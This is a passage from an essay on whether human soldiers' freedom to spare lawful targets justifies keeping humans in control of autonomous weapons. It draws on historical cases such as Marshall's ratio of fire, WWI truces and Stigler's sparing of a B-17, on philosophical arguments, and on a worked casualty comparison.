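A soldier may hold fire because the law or an order requires it, rather than out of mercy, doubt or moral intuition. A soldier who refuses to shoot a prisoner is obeying the law, however much courage that takes, and one who follows strict rules of engagement is obeying orders. The ICRC points out that a state may, for political or operational reasons, forbid its forces to use lethal force where IHL would allow it. The commander who wrote such an order may have been merciful, but the soldier who follows it has not made that choice, and a machine could follow it as well.

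Fear and tactical prudence are harder to rule out because they can lead to the same behaviour. Scharre's team was hiding above a village, and a shot would have given away their position. When they later fought the Taliban, the noise brought everyone out of their homes. So they had a good tactical reason not to shoot the girl, even if they felt nothing for her. The better evidence of a moral motive is that nobody raised the possibility of shooting her when they discussed tactics afterwards. At Anzio, prudence favoured shooting. A sergeant complained that the German would now tell his friends exactly where the British trenches were.

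Truces that soldiers keep for mutual benefit depend on each side expecting the same treatment from the other, and they may collapse once one side starts shooting. Orwell had no reason to expect anything in return from the man with the trousers. Motives can also be mixed, as when the Union general Ulysses Grant spared Confederates fleeing Richmond in the American Civil War, partly because he hoped to capture them soon.

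One can separate these motives by asking whether the soldier would still have held fire without the other reason. Lussu's account is useful because he had perfect cover and time to think, so fear and haste are unlikely explanations. A count of soldiers who did not fire would not show why they held fire.

### Whether mercy can be owed

Philosophers call an act supererogatory if it is good to do but not wrong to leave undone, such as giving a kidney to a stranger. Walzer compares the refusals to shoot in the naked-soldier cases to such acts, except that the soldiers did less than the rules permitted rather than more than morality requires. If he is right, the man in the bath had no right to mercy, and Graves's sergeant did not wrong him.

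Zając reaches a similar conclusion by asking what rights an enemy fighter has. In his view, these are the protections in IHL, such as the rights not to suffer needlessly and not to be killed after surrendering. He suspects that when critics of autonomous weapons demand more respect for enemy fighters than the law requires, they mean that attackers should show mercy at least sometimes. He denies that anyone has a right to such mercy.

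He also identifies a problem with treating mercy as supererogatory. A kidney donor gives up something of his own, but a soldier who spares an enemy risks his comrades' safety as well as his own, because the enemy may fight them later. Zając thinks that a commanding general has legal authority to impose that risk on his troops and that an ordinary soldier does not. An act of mercy may therefore wrong the soldier's own side. Lussu felt this difficulty himself, since he recognised obligations to his men and believed it was his duty to fire.

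Other philosophers would say that soldiers sometimes owe it to an enemy not to shoot. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, revisionist just war theorists deny that the current law of armed conflict is morally justified in itself, and most of them think that individuals should follow their conscience when law and morality conflict. Many revisionists hold that people lose their right not to be attacked only if they are responsible for an unjust threat. On that view, a conscript defending his country against an unjust invasion keeps that right, so an invader who spares him is giving him what he is owed.

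If Scharre is right that killing the girl would have been wrong, the soldiers had a duty to let her go and were not being generous. This makes intuition a stronger basis than mercy for objecting to a machine that attacks every lawful target. If some lawful killings are morally forbidden, the machine wrongs its victims each time it carries one out, whereas if mercy is optional, a machine without it lacks a virtue but may wrong nobody.

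A middle position is that mercy is what moral philosophers call an imperfect duty. Someone may have a duty to give to charity without owing money to any particular person who asks. Likewise, a soldier might have a duty to show mercy sometimes, although no individual enemy could demand it. A force that never spared anyone would then be failing in its duty, even if each killing was permissible on its own. This would explain why a policy of attacking every lawful target seems troubling, but not how much mercy is enough.

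Armies can also turn a merciful practice into a rule. Francis Lieber's code for the Union army in the American Civil War forbade soldiers to fire on sentries and outposts except to drive them back to their lines. Under that rule, a soldier who spared a lone sentry was following orders. Walzer explains that broader limits like this have not lasted because they favour the larger and better-equipped army, and the weaker side refuses to accept them.

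### Whether mercy is arbitrary

Orwell might have shot the next man who ran along the trench with his trousers fastened. That seems unfair, because trousers have no bearing on whether someone deserves to live. One reply is that the second man could not complain if neither man had a right to mercy. Another is that the trousers were only what made Orwell notice that the runner was a person like himself. This explains why Orwell held fire, but the second man would have been a person too, so it doesn't show that Orwell had a better reason to spare the first.

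Some arbitrariness may be tolerable if the alternative is that everyone dies. If a soldier could shoot two men but spares one on a whim, the other is no worse off than if the soldier had shot both. An army that abolished mercy for the sake of equal treatment would be levelling down, since it would make the first man worse off without helping the second.

That defence is weaker when soldiers consistently show mercy to some kinds of people more than others. Orwell spared someone who seemed "similar to yourself", and soldiers may recognise that similarity more easily in some people than in others. Heller cites research suggesting that people are more likely to draw on their own experience to understand members of their own group than to understand outsiders. In all five of Walzer's stories, European soldiers faced other Europeans. A head of state who pardoned only prisoners of his own race would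 wrong the rest, even though none of them had a right to a pardon. The same objection would apply to soldiers who spared only enemies who resembled them. Scharre's team recognised a child's claim despite wide differences of language and culture, but an intuition about small children would protect few adults.

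## Historical evidence of soldiers holding fire

Orwell's and Scharre's stories show that soldiers sometimes let people go, but not how often they decline a lawful shot, which premise 2 leaves open. S. L. A. Marshall, an American journalist and army historian, probably had no data for his claim in *Men Against Fire* (1947) that at most a quarter of American infantrymen in the Second World War fired their weapons in battle. For decades, many people took his figure as a measure of how often soldiers hold fire, which would mean that a machine that always fired would remove a huge amount of restraint. But even an accurate count of men who did not fire would include many who were frightened or had nothing to shoot at.

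### Marshall's ratio of fire

Marshall used the term "ratio of fire" for the share of soldiers who fire in a battle. He described it loosely, as Fredric Smoler showed in American Heritage (1989). In one passage, Marshall wrote that 75 percent of men "will not fire or will not persist in firing". In another, he wrote that on average no more than 15 percent fired at all during an entire engagement. A man who fired twice and then stopped would count as a non-firer only in the first passage.

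Marshall said his figures came from group interviews. After a night battle on Makin Island in the Pacific in November 1943, he gathered the survivors and spent four days reconstructing the fight from their answers. In *Men Against Fire* he claimed to have interviewed about 400 infantry companies. He put the number at 603 in later lectures and at "something over 500" by 1957.

Roger Spiller, a historian at the US Army's staff college, published an investigation of these claims in 1988. Marshall had said he needed two to four days per company. Even at two days each, 400 companies would have taken 800 days, but Germany surrendered less than a year after Marshall reached Britain in June 1944. His wartime assistant, John Westover, could not remember Marshall ever asking who had fired. Spiller found no trace of the necessary calculations in Marshall's letters or surviving notebooks, and concluded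 that the systematic collection of data "appears to have been an invention".

Harold Leinbaugh, who had commanded an American rifle company in Europe, found one set of interview notes in a National Guard archive. In them, soldiers repeatedly mentioned firing their weapons. The army's published history of Makin, the battle that Marshall studied most closely, is based on his own manuscript and includes complaints about "trigger-happy" men shooting at bushes and trees.

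Chambers (2003), in *S. L. A. Marshall's Men Against Fire*, added the testimony of Frank Brennan, a lieutenant who escorted Marshall to several group interviews in Korea in 1953. Brennan remembered that firing came up only incidentally and that Marshall did not press the subject. Chambers concluded that Marshall's famous figure "was probably a guess". Brennan's testimony is consistent with the missing records, but it is weaker evidence because he was recalling events from 48 years earlier, in a different war.

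Engen (2011), in *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire*, points out that even if Marshall's numbers were accurate, they would not show that soldiers were unwilling to kill. Marshall could have asked most companies about only one battle, so he could not have known whether the same men always held back or different men did so each time. Some may have been afraid, exhausted, under orders to wait, or unable to see an enemy. Leinbaugh calculated that in a textbook attack by a division of 13,000 men, most units wait in reserve and only about 1,500 men advance. The other 11,500 could go the whole day without a reason to fire.

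Marshall offered several explanations, including fear and a general tendency to let others do the work. The one that became famous was that a normal man has an "inner and usually unrealized resistance toward killing a fellow man".

### The theory of an innate resistance to killing

Dave Grossman, a former US Army officer and military psychologist, built a wider theory on that explanation in his book *On Killing*. He argued that most healthy people have an inborn resistance to killing other people, so strong that soldiers will often die before they overcome it. He relied on Marshall's later reports that 55 percent of American infantrymen fired in Korea and over 90 percent in Vietnam, and credited the rise to new training that conditioned soldiers to shoot. The FBI Academy made the book required reading, and the US Military Academy at West Point added it to its curriculum.

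In *Killing for Their Country* (2008), Engen argued that neither biology nor history supports Grossman's theory. Grossman had claimed that animals rarely kill their own kind, but chimpanzees, wolves and lions do. He also allowed that normal people can kill when in a group, under authority, or facing a fleeing enemy. These exceptions cover much of warfare, since soldiers usually fight in groups and under orders. In Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, 65 percent of participants were willing to give a stranger what they believed was a lethal electric shock because an authority figure told them to.

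Engen, a historian, admits that he is no expert in biology, and his examples do not refute every version of the theory. Chimpanzees, close relatives of humans, can kill their own kind, but people could still find it hard to kill each other. He accepts that people may have some reluctance to kill, but thinks it is ethical in origin and comes from reasoning and upbringing.

The argument from restraint is stronger if Engen is right. A soldier who is physically unable to pull the trigger has not made a judgment about the person in front of him. He would fail to shoot Orwell's half-dressed runner, but he would also fail to shoot a man about to kill his comrades. Marshall considered this inability a defect that the army should train out of soldiers, and few people would want to preserve it for its own sake.

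### Canadian and American soldiers who fired

Engen also looked for wartime evidence of whether soldiers fired. In 1944 and 1945, the Canadian army gave infantry officers questionnaires shortly after they left combat, asking for candid comments on tactics and training. *Against A Noble Lie* (2021), Book and Sword's review of Engen's later book, reports that he read 161 of them and found no complaint that the men fired too little. A more common complaint was that the men wasted ammunition and gave away their positions. British and Canadian weapons specialists, who studied more than 100 rifle companies in north-west Europe, do not seem to have noticed widespread non-firing either.

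An officer would surely have noticed if three-quarters of his riflemen were not fighting, so the questionnaires are strong evidence that Marshall's claim does not hold for all armies, but weaker evidence about American troops. Engen found some wartime complaints about men who did not fire, nearly all in US Army reports, so Marshall may have exaggerated a real problem.

The questionnaires provide very little evidence about mercy, because they record only officers' opinions of the overall volume of fire. An officer could not easily tell if one of his men was aiming high on purpose, and he would have had no reason to complain about a man who fired all morning and let a single German escape. Canadian training also taught soldiers to hold their fire until it would be effective, so a soldier who did not shoot could have been showing good discipline.

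In 1987 Russell Glenn surveyed 258 American veterans of the 1st Cavalry Division about their service in Vietnam, and HistoryNet carries his 2002 summary of the results. Only nine of them, or 3.5 percent, said they had never fired at the enemy. Since veterans might be ashamed to admit this, Glenn also asked about their comrades. The respondents estimated that about 84 percent of the men with individual weapons had fired in a typical engagement.

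The veterans gave many reasons why the remaining 16 percent did not fire. Of those who explained why a comrade had not fired, 80 percent mentioned fear, which usually passed. Some men had other jobs, such as treating the wounded or directing artillery. Others could not shoot without hitting their own side, or had rifles that jammed. Several veterans recalled letting enemy troops walk through an ambush because the Americans were badly outnumbered. Glenn's closest example of a moral refusal is a medic who was a conscientious objector and would not have fired even to save his platoon. But the medic refused to use a weapon at all, which is different from deciding to spare a particular enemy. Because Glenn asked why men failed to fight, the survey may have missed soldiers who fought and sometimes showed mercy.

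In *An Intimate History of Killing* (1999), the historian Joanna Bourke drew on letters, diaries and memoirs by British, American and Australian soldiers from the two world wars and Vietnam. Many of the writers described killing with excitement or pride. Some of this may be boasting, and her sources cannot show what share of soldiers felt this way. But they make it hard to argue that nearly everyone who kills in war must first overcome a deep revulsion.

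### Truces in the trenches

The best evidence that large numbers of soldiers held fire comes from the First World War. In *Trench warfare, 1914-1918* (1980), Ashworth, a British sociologist, studied what soldiers called "live and let live", an unspoken arrangement in which each side refrained from attacking as long as the other did. According to Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Ashworth used diaries, letters and reminiscences from nearly all of the 57 British divisions, averaging just over three sources per division. A division had thousands of men and could spend years at the front, so three accounts can show that live and let live occurred there but are weak evidence of how often.

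The truces took several forms. The famous one at Christmas 1914 was open, and soldiers from both sides met between the trenches to exchange gifts. Some popular versions wrongly add that the authorities hushed it up or punished the men involved, or that troops then refused to go on fighting.

Most live-and-let-live arrangements were less conspicuous. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Conspiring with the Enemy and Cooperating in Warfare* describes how each side shelled the other at regular times so that the men opposite could expect the shells and avoid them. A headquarters that counted only the shells fired would have thought the sector was active. Patrols that met in the dark pretended not to see each other. *Why Blackadder Goes Forth could have been a lot funnier*, an essay on the truces, quotes a staff captain who was astonished to find Germans walking about within rifle range while the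 soldiers facing them took no notice. He privately resolved to end this.

Ashworth concluded that raids did more than anything else to destroy the system. Commanders ordered small parties to attack the enemy's trenches. Axelrod explains that soldiers could not fake these raids as they could fake a bombardment, because headquarters could check for prisoners if a raid succeeded and casualties if it failed. Raids also gave the other side a reason to retaliate.

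Axelrod used the truces to illustrate a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both attack than if neither does. When the same two sides meet day after day, each can punish an attack later, so both may do better by holding back. In *Methodology as ideology*, Gelman denies that soldiers generally faced a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks the simpler explanation is that holding fire reduced a soldier's own risk immediately.

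Neither explanation requires any concern for the enemy. Some men no doubt felt such concern, but the truces are mainly evidence that people will hold fire on a large scale when they are vulnerable to the same enemy every day. An army that replaced those men with machines would lose that motive. Much of this restraint also does not meet this report's definition of discretionary restraint, because the soldiers were often defying orders to be more aggressive.

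### Franz Stigler and Charlie Brown

In one of the best-documented acts of individual mercy, a German fighter ace spared an American bomber over Germany on December 20, 1943. According to The West Virginia Encyclopedia, Charlie Brown was flying his crew's first mission, to Bremen, when enemy fire crippled their B-17. The ace, Franz Stigler, caught up with the bomber and could easily have shot it down. Instead he flew beside it for a while, saluted and turned away, and the bomber got back to England.

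Stigler later explained, as quoted by Snopes, that he "didn't have the heart to finish off those brave men", and that shooting at them would have been like shooting at a man in a parachute. The law now protects people who parachute from an aircraft in distress, but it does not protect the crew of a damaged bomber merely because they are struggling to get home. These men had not surrendered, and if they made it back they could bomb Germany again. Stigler's mercy went beyond the law because he applied the reason for protecting parachutists to people the rule did not cover. His orders may not have left him any choice, however, since shooting down bombers was his job.

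The story is unusually well supported because both men told it. Brown began searching for the German pilot in the 1980s, and Stigler wrote to him in 1990. Later accounts disagree on how they found each other. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Goodwill in wartime* (2013), Brown placed an advertisement in a newsletter for German pilots and the two men met in a Florida hotel. In the University of Houston's version, a friend of Brown's wrote to the newsletter and they met in Seattle. These differences do not cast much doubt on what happened in the air, because Brown had been looking for the pilot before Stigler contacted him. Stigler's motive is less certain because the evidence for it is what he said decades later.

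The story could easily have been lost. When Brown returned to England, his superiors told him to forget the incident because the story would make the enemy look good and hurt morale. If either man had died in the war, or if Stigler had missed the newsletter, historians would probably have at most one man's account.

### Drone crews who decline to fire

Drone crews are a useful modern case because they do not share a battlefield with their targets, so fear for their own lives cannot explain why they hold fire. The military scholar Peter Lee, a former Royal Air Force chaplain, interviewed crews who flew Britain's armed Reaper drones. *Inside Britain's Reaper Force* (Chapa, 2018), a review of Lee's resulting book, describes an incident in Afghanistan. An armed man came out of a compound as friendly troops approached, in an area where Taliban fighters had been attacking them. The crew had every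 approval they needed to fire, but one of them recalled that "the tiny details weren't right", and the pilot insisted that the man was a farmer. The pilot did not fire, even after the controller on the ground told him that soldiers would die because of him.

The pilot was free to refuse because the controller's clearance permitted the strike but did not order it. In missions like this one, a strike requires both the controller's clearance and the pilot's separate consent, so either of them can prevent it.

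The Conversation describes another incident, in which a Reaper crew was about to attack when the sensor operator thought he had glimpsed a second person near the target. The pilot had seen no one else. Their rules of engagement allowed them to fire, but they called off the attack because they might have killed a bystander.

In both cases the crew held fire because they were in doubt. The pilot would presumably have fired if he had believed that the armed man was a Taliban fighter. The incidents therefore show people declining strikes that others had authorised, but not anyone sparing a person he believed to be an enemy. The pilot's restraint may not even have gone beyond IHL, given the presumption of civilian status.

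In another case Lee recorded, it was the crew who wanted to shoot. An enemy sniper team kept firing through a hole in a wall and then retreating into a building. Each time the snipers went inside, the rules of engagement required the crew to identify them again. The crew practically begged for clearance, but the ground commander followed the rules and refused, and the snipers hit a British soldier. The pilot said he had never come closer to firing without permission. The restraint in this case came from written rules and a commander willing to apply them.

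These stories are not a representative sample of what crews normally do, because Lee asked people for their most memorable experiences. Chapa warns that readers cannot tell from the book how often such dilemmas arise. War on the Rocks' *"Drone Ethics" and the Civil-Military Gap* similarly complains that American crews, a very large force, have become known through the accounts of a handful of people.

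### Why there is no reliable rate

To calculate a rate of discretionary restraint, a historian would need to know how many times soldiers could have attacked a lawful target and how many times they chose not to. Nobody recorded either number. The share of men who did not fire cannot be used instead, even as an upper limit, because it leaves out restraint by men who did fire, such as a rifleman who shoots at ten men and spares another. It also includes men who spared nobody, such as a medic who never had a target.

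Counting stories doesn't show how common restraint is either, because most acts of restraint probably leave no record. A killing leaves a body and often a report. A man who is spared usually never learns that an enemy chose not to shoot him, as Orwell's runner presumably didn't. The soldier who spared him may not mention it, particularly if his comrades would object. A hundred surviving stories could mean 1,000 acts of restraint if one in ten left a record, or 100,000 if one in a thousand did.

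Other pressures make mercy look more common than it was. Memoirists choose what to include, and sparing a helpless enemy reflects well on them. Often nobody else could contradict their account. Three of Walzer's five stories come from Orwell, Graves and Owen, who were exceptionally gifted writers and may not have been typical soldiers. We have no reason to expect these pressures to cancel out the loss of other stories.

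The evidence is still enough to support premise 2, that people sometimes decline lawful attacks. The accounts come from several wars and from people in very different positions, including infantrymen in trenches and a fighter pilot. The people Stigler spared confirmed what he did. Some of the other accounts may be embellished, but they are very unlikely to all be false.

This evidence is not enough for anyone who values restraint because it spares lives. In the invented example of 1,000 encounters, the machine shot 15 fewer civilians than the soldiers did. If every life counts equally, the soldiers' restraint outweighs the machine's accuracy only if they spare more than 15 of the 900 lawful targets, or about 1.7 percent. No historical source can show whether real soldiers spare more or less than that percentage.

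Air forces could collect better figures on drone strikes by logging every clearance to fire, whether the crew used it, and the crew's reason if they did not. The reasons would need careful handling, because a pilot who felt pity for an enemy might find it safer to tell his commander that he had been unsure of the target.

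## Whether the freedom not to shoot has value in itself

There is no record of how many people soldiers have spared, and the number may be small. Premise 3, that restraint is worth keeping, could still hold if the freedom to spare someone matters whether or not soldiers use it. People similarly value having a vote, even though a single vote almost never decides an election.

### Leveringhaus's argument from human agency

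In *What's so bad about killer robots?*, the political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus (2016) granted that autonomous weapons only execute targeting decisions made by their programmers. He objected to them because they replace human agency in war with artificial agency, meaning a machine's capacity to act on its surroundings and change them, without the ability to do otherwise. A soldier ordered to shoot can refuse at the last moment, but a machine will attack a person once it has picked him, though its programmer may not foresee when, where or whom it will attack.

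Shany and Shereshevsky quote Leveringhaus's remark that the person under attack is "still a fellow human being with one life to live". A soldier who sees this may put his gun down out of pity, which a machine cannot do. Leveringhaus concludes that people can keep their humanity in war only if someone at the point of attack remains free not to pull the trigger.

The argument so far doesn't explain why the freedom matters when the soldier would be right to shoot. Leveringhaus gave a reason in a 2017 ICRC blog post, *Distance, weapons technology and humanity in armed conflict*. He argued that the decision to kill is one of the gravest a person can make, so there should be an opportunity to reconsider it, even if the target is lawful. He still thinks it would sometimes be wrong not to shoot, for example when a hostage taker is threatening a small child.

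In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, Leveringhaus (2022) answered the objection that enemy fighters have no right to be spared. He wrote that rights "do not always tell the whole moral story", because killing is rarely desirable even when it is permissible. This is a good reason to be glad when soldiers spare people, but it does not show that the freedom to spare them has value if they never use it. The point about reconsidering a grave decision is stronger, because reconsidering is worthwhile even if the decision never changes, as when a court of appeal upholds every sentence in a year.

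### Choice without compassion

Shany and Shereshevsky build on Leveringhaus, but they value the freedom to choose not to shoot even when a soldier acts on a "sheer whim" rather than out of pity. Their argument does not depend on soldiers being kind, so it avoids the familiar difficulty that anyone who praises soldiers' compassion must also account for their cruelty.

Shany and Shereshevsky think the freedom not to shoot matters to both the soldier and the target. It lets the soldier remain more than the role war has given him. It also lets the target believe that his fate is still open, whereas a machine makes events on the battlefield follow a predetermined course. They draw on Raz's idea that an autonomous person is partly the author of his own life, and extend it from having choices to living among others who have them. They argue that a dignified life includes the perception that nobody's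 life is determined in advance.

The claim about soldiers is the weaker half of the argument. Shany and Shereshevsky say that people in battle need some choice to preserve their humanity, but a soldier replaced by a machine is no longer in battle, and he has lost the freedom not to shoot only in the sense that nobody is asking him to shoot.

The claim about targets depends on an open outcome being better than a fixed one, which is not always true. A prisoner whose guard might shoot him on a whim has a more open future than a prisoner whose mechanical guard cannot shoot, and he is worse off for it. An open outcome helps only someone who would otherwise die. Shany and Shereshevsky could reply that they defend only the freedom to hold back from lawful attacks. But an army that lets a person decide cannot give him only that freedom, so their argument does not avoid the question of cruelty as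 fully as they hope.

### What a target gains from a remote chance of mercy

Suppose soldiers spare one lawful target in 100,000. This slightly improves each target's chance of living, but a machine that jams once in 100,000 attacks would improve it just as much. If human choice gives the target anything more, it must be hope or a better kind of treatment.

Heyns, as Shany and Shereshevsky quote him, thought that a machine's victims have "no avenue, futile or not, of appealing to the humanity of the enemy". This implies that being able to appeal matters even when the appeal is futile. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher doubted that. He asked whether a terror bombing is any less cruel because the aircraft's commander might in principle show mercy, if hoping for it is as futile as it would be with a machine.

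Most targets could not hope for mercy from a human anyway. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller points out that someone about to die from a bomb or an artillery shell cannot tell whether a person or a machine fired it. Even up close, the target may not be able to tell, because the same vehicle may be able to switch between remote control and autonomous operation. Heller also cites Duncan MacIntosh's suggestion that a human killer can make death worse, because the victim knows that the killer could take pity on him and will not.

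Resting the argument on what targets believe raises a further problem. If what matters is their belief that someone might relent, an army could preserve that belief by keeping secret which of its weapons are autonomous. Nobody would accept this as a solution, so the value of choice cannot lie mainly in the target's state of mind.

The remaining possibility is that a soldier's freedom not to shoot means the target is treated better, even if he is no more likely to survive. Imagine two governors with the power to pardon condemned prisoners, neither of whom has ever granted a pardon. One reads every petition carefully and the other throws them away unopened. The first governor's prisoners die too, but she has considered whether each of them should. It seems reasonable to say that she treats them better, even though their odds are the same. If a soldier's freedom benefits a target in this way,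 the power to spare the target is not enough, because the second governor has that power too. The soldier must also give the target at least a moment's thought, and in a firefight he might not.

### The programmer's earlier choice

A machine attacks because people built it, programmed it and sent it out, and each of them could have refused. Heller therefore denies that autonomous weapons decide anything. When one kills, he writes, "a human has decided to kill", and that human is whoever determined what kinds of people and objects it would attack. He notes that even Sparrow, a critic of these weapons, allowed in *Robots and respect* (2016) that we might see the robot as a tool an officer uses to try to kill someone whose identity is not yet settled.

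Leveringhaus accepts most of this. He calls a person's decision to send a machine against enemy fighters a macro-choice, and the machine's selection of one fighter over another a micro-choice. He doesn't think the micro-choice insults the victim's dignity. A gunner who shells enemy positions also kills whoever happens to be there, and often a particular man dies only because he was a combatant in the wrong place. Leveringhaus objects instead that nobody can take the decision back after the macro-choice.

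Ordinary weapons share this feature to some degree. No one can recall a bullet or a shell after firing it. Heller adds the example of the Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s. A helicopter crew launches it after a sonar contact, and it then seeks any submarine within range. The Cold War CAPTOR mine lay in deep water and fired a torpedo at any Soviet submarine that came near enough. Few people objected to either weapon on ethical grounds.

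A sniper's bullet and a drone that circles for hours differ in how much can happen between the last human choice and the death. The bullet takes about a second, and very little that could change the sniper's mind will happen in that time. While the drone circles, a man could come out of a trench holding up his trousers, as one did in front of Orwell. Orwell had presumably made the macro-choice to shoot at Fascists when he joined the war, but he held fire because of something he saw on the day. A programmer can refuse to attack enemy soldiers in general, but she cannot respond to something that has not yet happened when she writes the program.

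So a human does make the earlier choice, but it is a choice about something else. For the same reason, human control at other stages is only a partial answer to Leveringhaus. Nathan Wood, of the Hamburg University of Technology, argues that limits set before launch can preserve clear lines of responsibility and control even if nobody supervises the weapon afterwards. An article in Just Security describes control as a series of human judgments made throughout a system's life. Both may be right, even about a system that no one can stop when the man with the trousers appears. Leveringhaus's point also applies to mines and some missiles, and he accepts that many established weapons are more morally problematic than people commonly assume.

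### A machine that spares people at random

A thought experiment helps to separate choice from its results. In the invented example used earlier, soldiers let 45 of 900 lawful targets go, or 5 percent. A machine with a random number generator that cancels 5 percent of its attacks would spare about as many. Nobody, including its programmer, could know in advance who would live. If the argument requires only that the outcome be open, this machine meets the requirement.

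The machine is an improvement, since about 45 more people survive. It still seems unlikely to satisfy anyone who shares Leveringhaus's worry, though it is hard to say why.

A physical process settles what the machine does, but this may not make it less free than soldiers, because physical processes may settle what they do too. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018) rejects the idea that determinism by itself rules out agency, and follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in tying freedom to behaviour too complex to explain in any other way. If agency can survive determinism, the ability to do otherwise has to mean something more modest, for example that a soldier would have held fire if he had noticed a good reason to. The random machine fails this test because it gives the target the same 5 percent chance of living whether he is bathing or loading a rifle.

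Shany and Shereshevsky might answer that the machine's restraint is still pre-scripted. They make this point in a footnote about machines that imitate human leniency, though they are unsure how much such machines would affect their argument from choice. The point is half right about the random machine, because the army has fixed how many people to spare but not which ones. The machine's restraint still lacks someone who chooses to spare this person.

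On their view, that person need not be merciful. A soldier might toss a coin over each enemy in his sights and shoot if it lands heads. He is human, he could ignore the coin at any time, and he spares about half of his targets. Most people would still find him appalling because he could consider his victims and chooses not to, which is much the same reason that the random machine disappoints them.

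The coin-tossing soldier is a serious problem for the claim that a whim is enough. Unlike a coin toss, a whim belongs to someone, who can later regret it or meet the man he spared, as Stigler met Brown. But the target would find it hard to tell the two apart. The defensible version of the argument is narrower than Shany and Shereshevsky's. It is that before one person kills another, somebody should be able to take in who is there and act on what they see. A machine that itself responded to who was there would be a harder case for this argument than one that acted at random.

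### Heller against the human as good in itself

Heller attacks a wider group of arguments that killing by machines is wrong whatever its results. He accuses their defenders of treating the human as good in itself. As he reads them, they believe that killing is acceptable only when the killer has moral judgment, suffers for what he does, risks his own life and can recognise his victim's humanity.

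He usually replies that soldiers and accepted weapons fail the same tests. Few people in a firefight have time to reflect on the gravity of taking life. A bomber crew at 25,000 feet risks little and sees nobody's face. He finds nothing dignified about slowly bleeding to death from a soldier's badly aimed bullet, and thinks a victim might reasonably prefer an accurate machine. A machine would also not choose its victims out of racial or religious hatred.

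These replies work well against anyone who says that only machines reduce people to data points. They are less effective against Leveringhaus, who agrees that existing weapons raise the same problem and rejects the dignity objection. Heller also argues that nearly 90 percent of soldiers will kill when the law entitles them to, so the "mere possibility" of mercy counts for little. But that figure comes from statistics on how many men shot at the enemy in Vietnam, which do not measure how often they spared someone. Even good evidence that soldiers rarely spare anyone would not refute a claim that the freedom to do so matters however seldom they use it.

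Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, deny that critics think people are even mostly good in war. They say it matters that machines are not human because machines have no conception of the value of life or the horror of a violent death. Soldiers who fire into a wood to find out whether anyone is there do not know whom they may hit, but they understand what it is to kill a person. Schwarz and Renic doubt that programming a system beforehand involves enough of this understanding to count as the same act as deciding in the moment. They think it makes no sense to judge people and machines by a single standard of effectiveness.

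Heller's *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* answers that they never explain why any of this would make war less violent. He suspects they are repeating the compassion argument, which says that a person must be involved because only people can choose not to kill. He rejects that argument because he expects mercy to lawful targets to do more harm than good. He adds that his own position, unlike theirs, is falsifiable, because machines may turn out never to obey the law better than soldiers.

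Heller's question is fair to ask of anyone who predicts a more humane war. It is unfair to someone who thinks that how a person comes to be killed matters apart from how many people die, because it assumes that view is wrong. His own view is also less testable than he suggests, since evidence could refute his forecast about machines but not his moral premise that casualties settle the matter. Still, Schwarz and Renic's argument most needs support where they assert that the killer's understanding matters without saying what it does for the person killed. A soldier who fully understands the horror of death may shoot just as readily as one who does not. The best explanation available to them is Leveringhaus's, that someone who understands what he is about to do can decide against it.

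### What the freedom is worth in lives

Heller's strongest charge is that his opponents would refuse machines that kill fewer civilians. This is true of some of them, such as Daniele Amoroso and colleagues, whom he quotes as holding that no improvement in performance could override the demands of human dignity. In his 2025 reply, Heller makes the same charge against Leveringhaus, but Leveringhaus had by then written that significant reductions in casualties could justify giving up human agency. Leveringhaus regards his own argument as weaker than an appeal to dignity, which would not allow this. His argument shows that something is lost when human agency is given up, and it puts the burden of proof on those who want the weapons.

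Shany and Shereshevsky make a similar concession and extend it to the law. They would base a requirement of human control on the right to life, but they accept that this right can give way to other considerations, including a machine's better compliance with IHL.

Neither specifies how large the gain must be. In the invented example, the random machine spares as many lawful targets as the soldiers do, but the soldiers shoot 15 more civilians in 1,000 encounters. The comparison therefore tests whether the freedom not to shoot is worth those extra deaths alone. An army that keeps the soldiers kills about one more civilian for every 67 human decisions. That is a lot of deaths to accept for a freedom that changes nothing in most of those encounters, and it is hard to believe that the civilians would agree to it.

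The argument is stronger when machines and soldiers make about the same number of mistakes. Keeping humans in the decision then causes no extra civilian deaths, so even a modest value in the freedom not to shoot could be enough to justify it. But more soldiers may die if keeping a person in the decision means sending them within range of the enemy. Heller cites the philosopher Bradley Strawser's principle that it is wrong to order people to take unnecessary lethal risks. The principle cannot settle whether the freedom not to shoot has value, because whether the risk is unnecessary depends on the answer. But it does make it easier to defend keeping a distant operator who can call off an attack than keeping a soldier in a trench.

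## Whether human discretion reduces harm on balance

Premise 3, that restraint is worth keeping, can also be defended on the ground that restraint saves lives. The symmetry objection to this version is that the freedom that allows a soldier to show mercy also allows him to be cruel, to panic or to take revenge. Although the law permits mercy and forbids murder, any person an army sends into battle is capable of both. Keeping people in the decision therefore saves lives on balance only if they spare more people through mercy than they kill through cruelty and mistakes.

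### A worked example

Suppose soldiers have 1,000 encounters with lawful targets and 200 with protected people, such as civilians and prisoners. They spare 50 of the lawful targets, kill the rest, and wrongly kill 10 of the protected people. A machine in the same encounters kills all the lawful targets and wrongly kills 4 protected people. If the outcome standard allows wrongful killings in at most 0.5 percent of encounters, the machine passes at 0.33 percent and the soldiers fail at 0.83 percent. But the soldiers kill 960 people in all, and the machine kills 1,004.

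Those totals count a fighter's death as heavily as a civilian's, which many people would reject, and they ignore what the 50 spared fighters do next. Let a protected person's life count as 1 and a spared fighter's life as w. Let c be the later cost of sparing one fighter, measured in protected lives. For example, c is 0.1 if one spared fighter in ten goes on to kill a civilian who would otherwise have lived. The soldiers' discretion then comes out ahead only if:

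50w > 6 + 50c, or equivalently w > 0.12 + c

If spared fighters do no further harm, human discretion reduces harm on balance only when a fighter's life counts for more than 12 percent of a civilian's. If c, the later harm per spared fighter measured in civilian lives, is 0.1, the threshold rises to 22 percent. Once c reaches 0.88, a fighter's life would have to count for more than a civilian's, and hardly anyone believes it does.

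More generally, if soldiers spare S more lawful targets than the machine does and wrongly kill E more protected people, w has to exceed E/S + c. In the example from earlier sections, the soldiers spared 45 lawful targets and shot 15 more civilians than the machine did, so w would have to exceed 0.33 + c.

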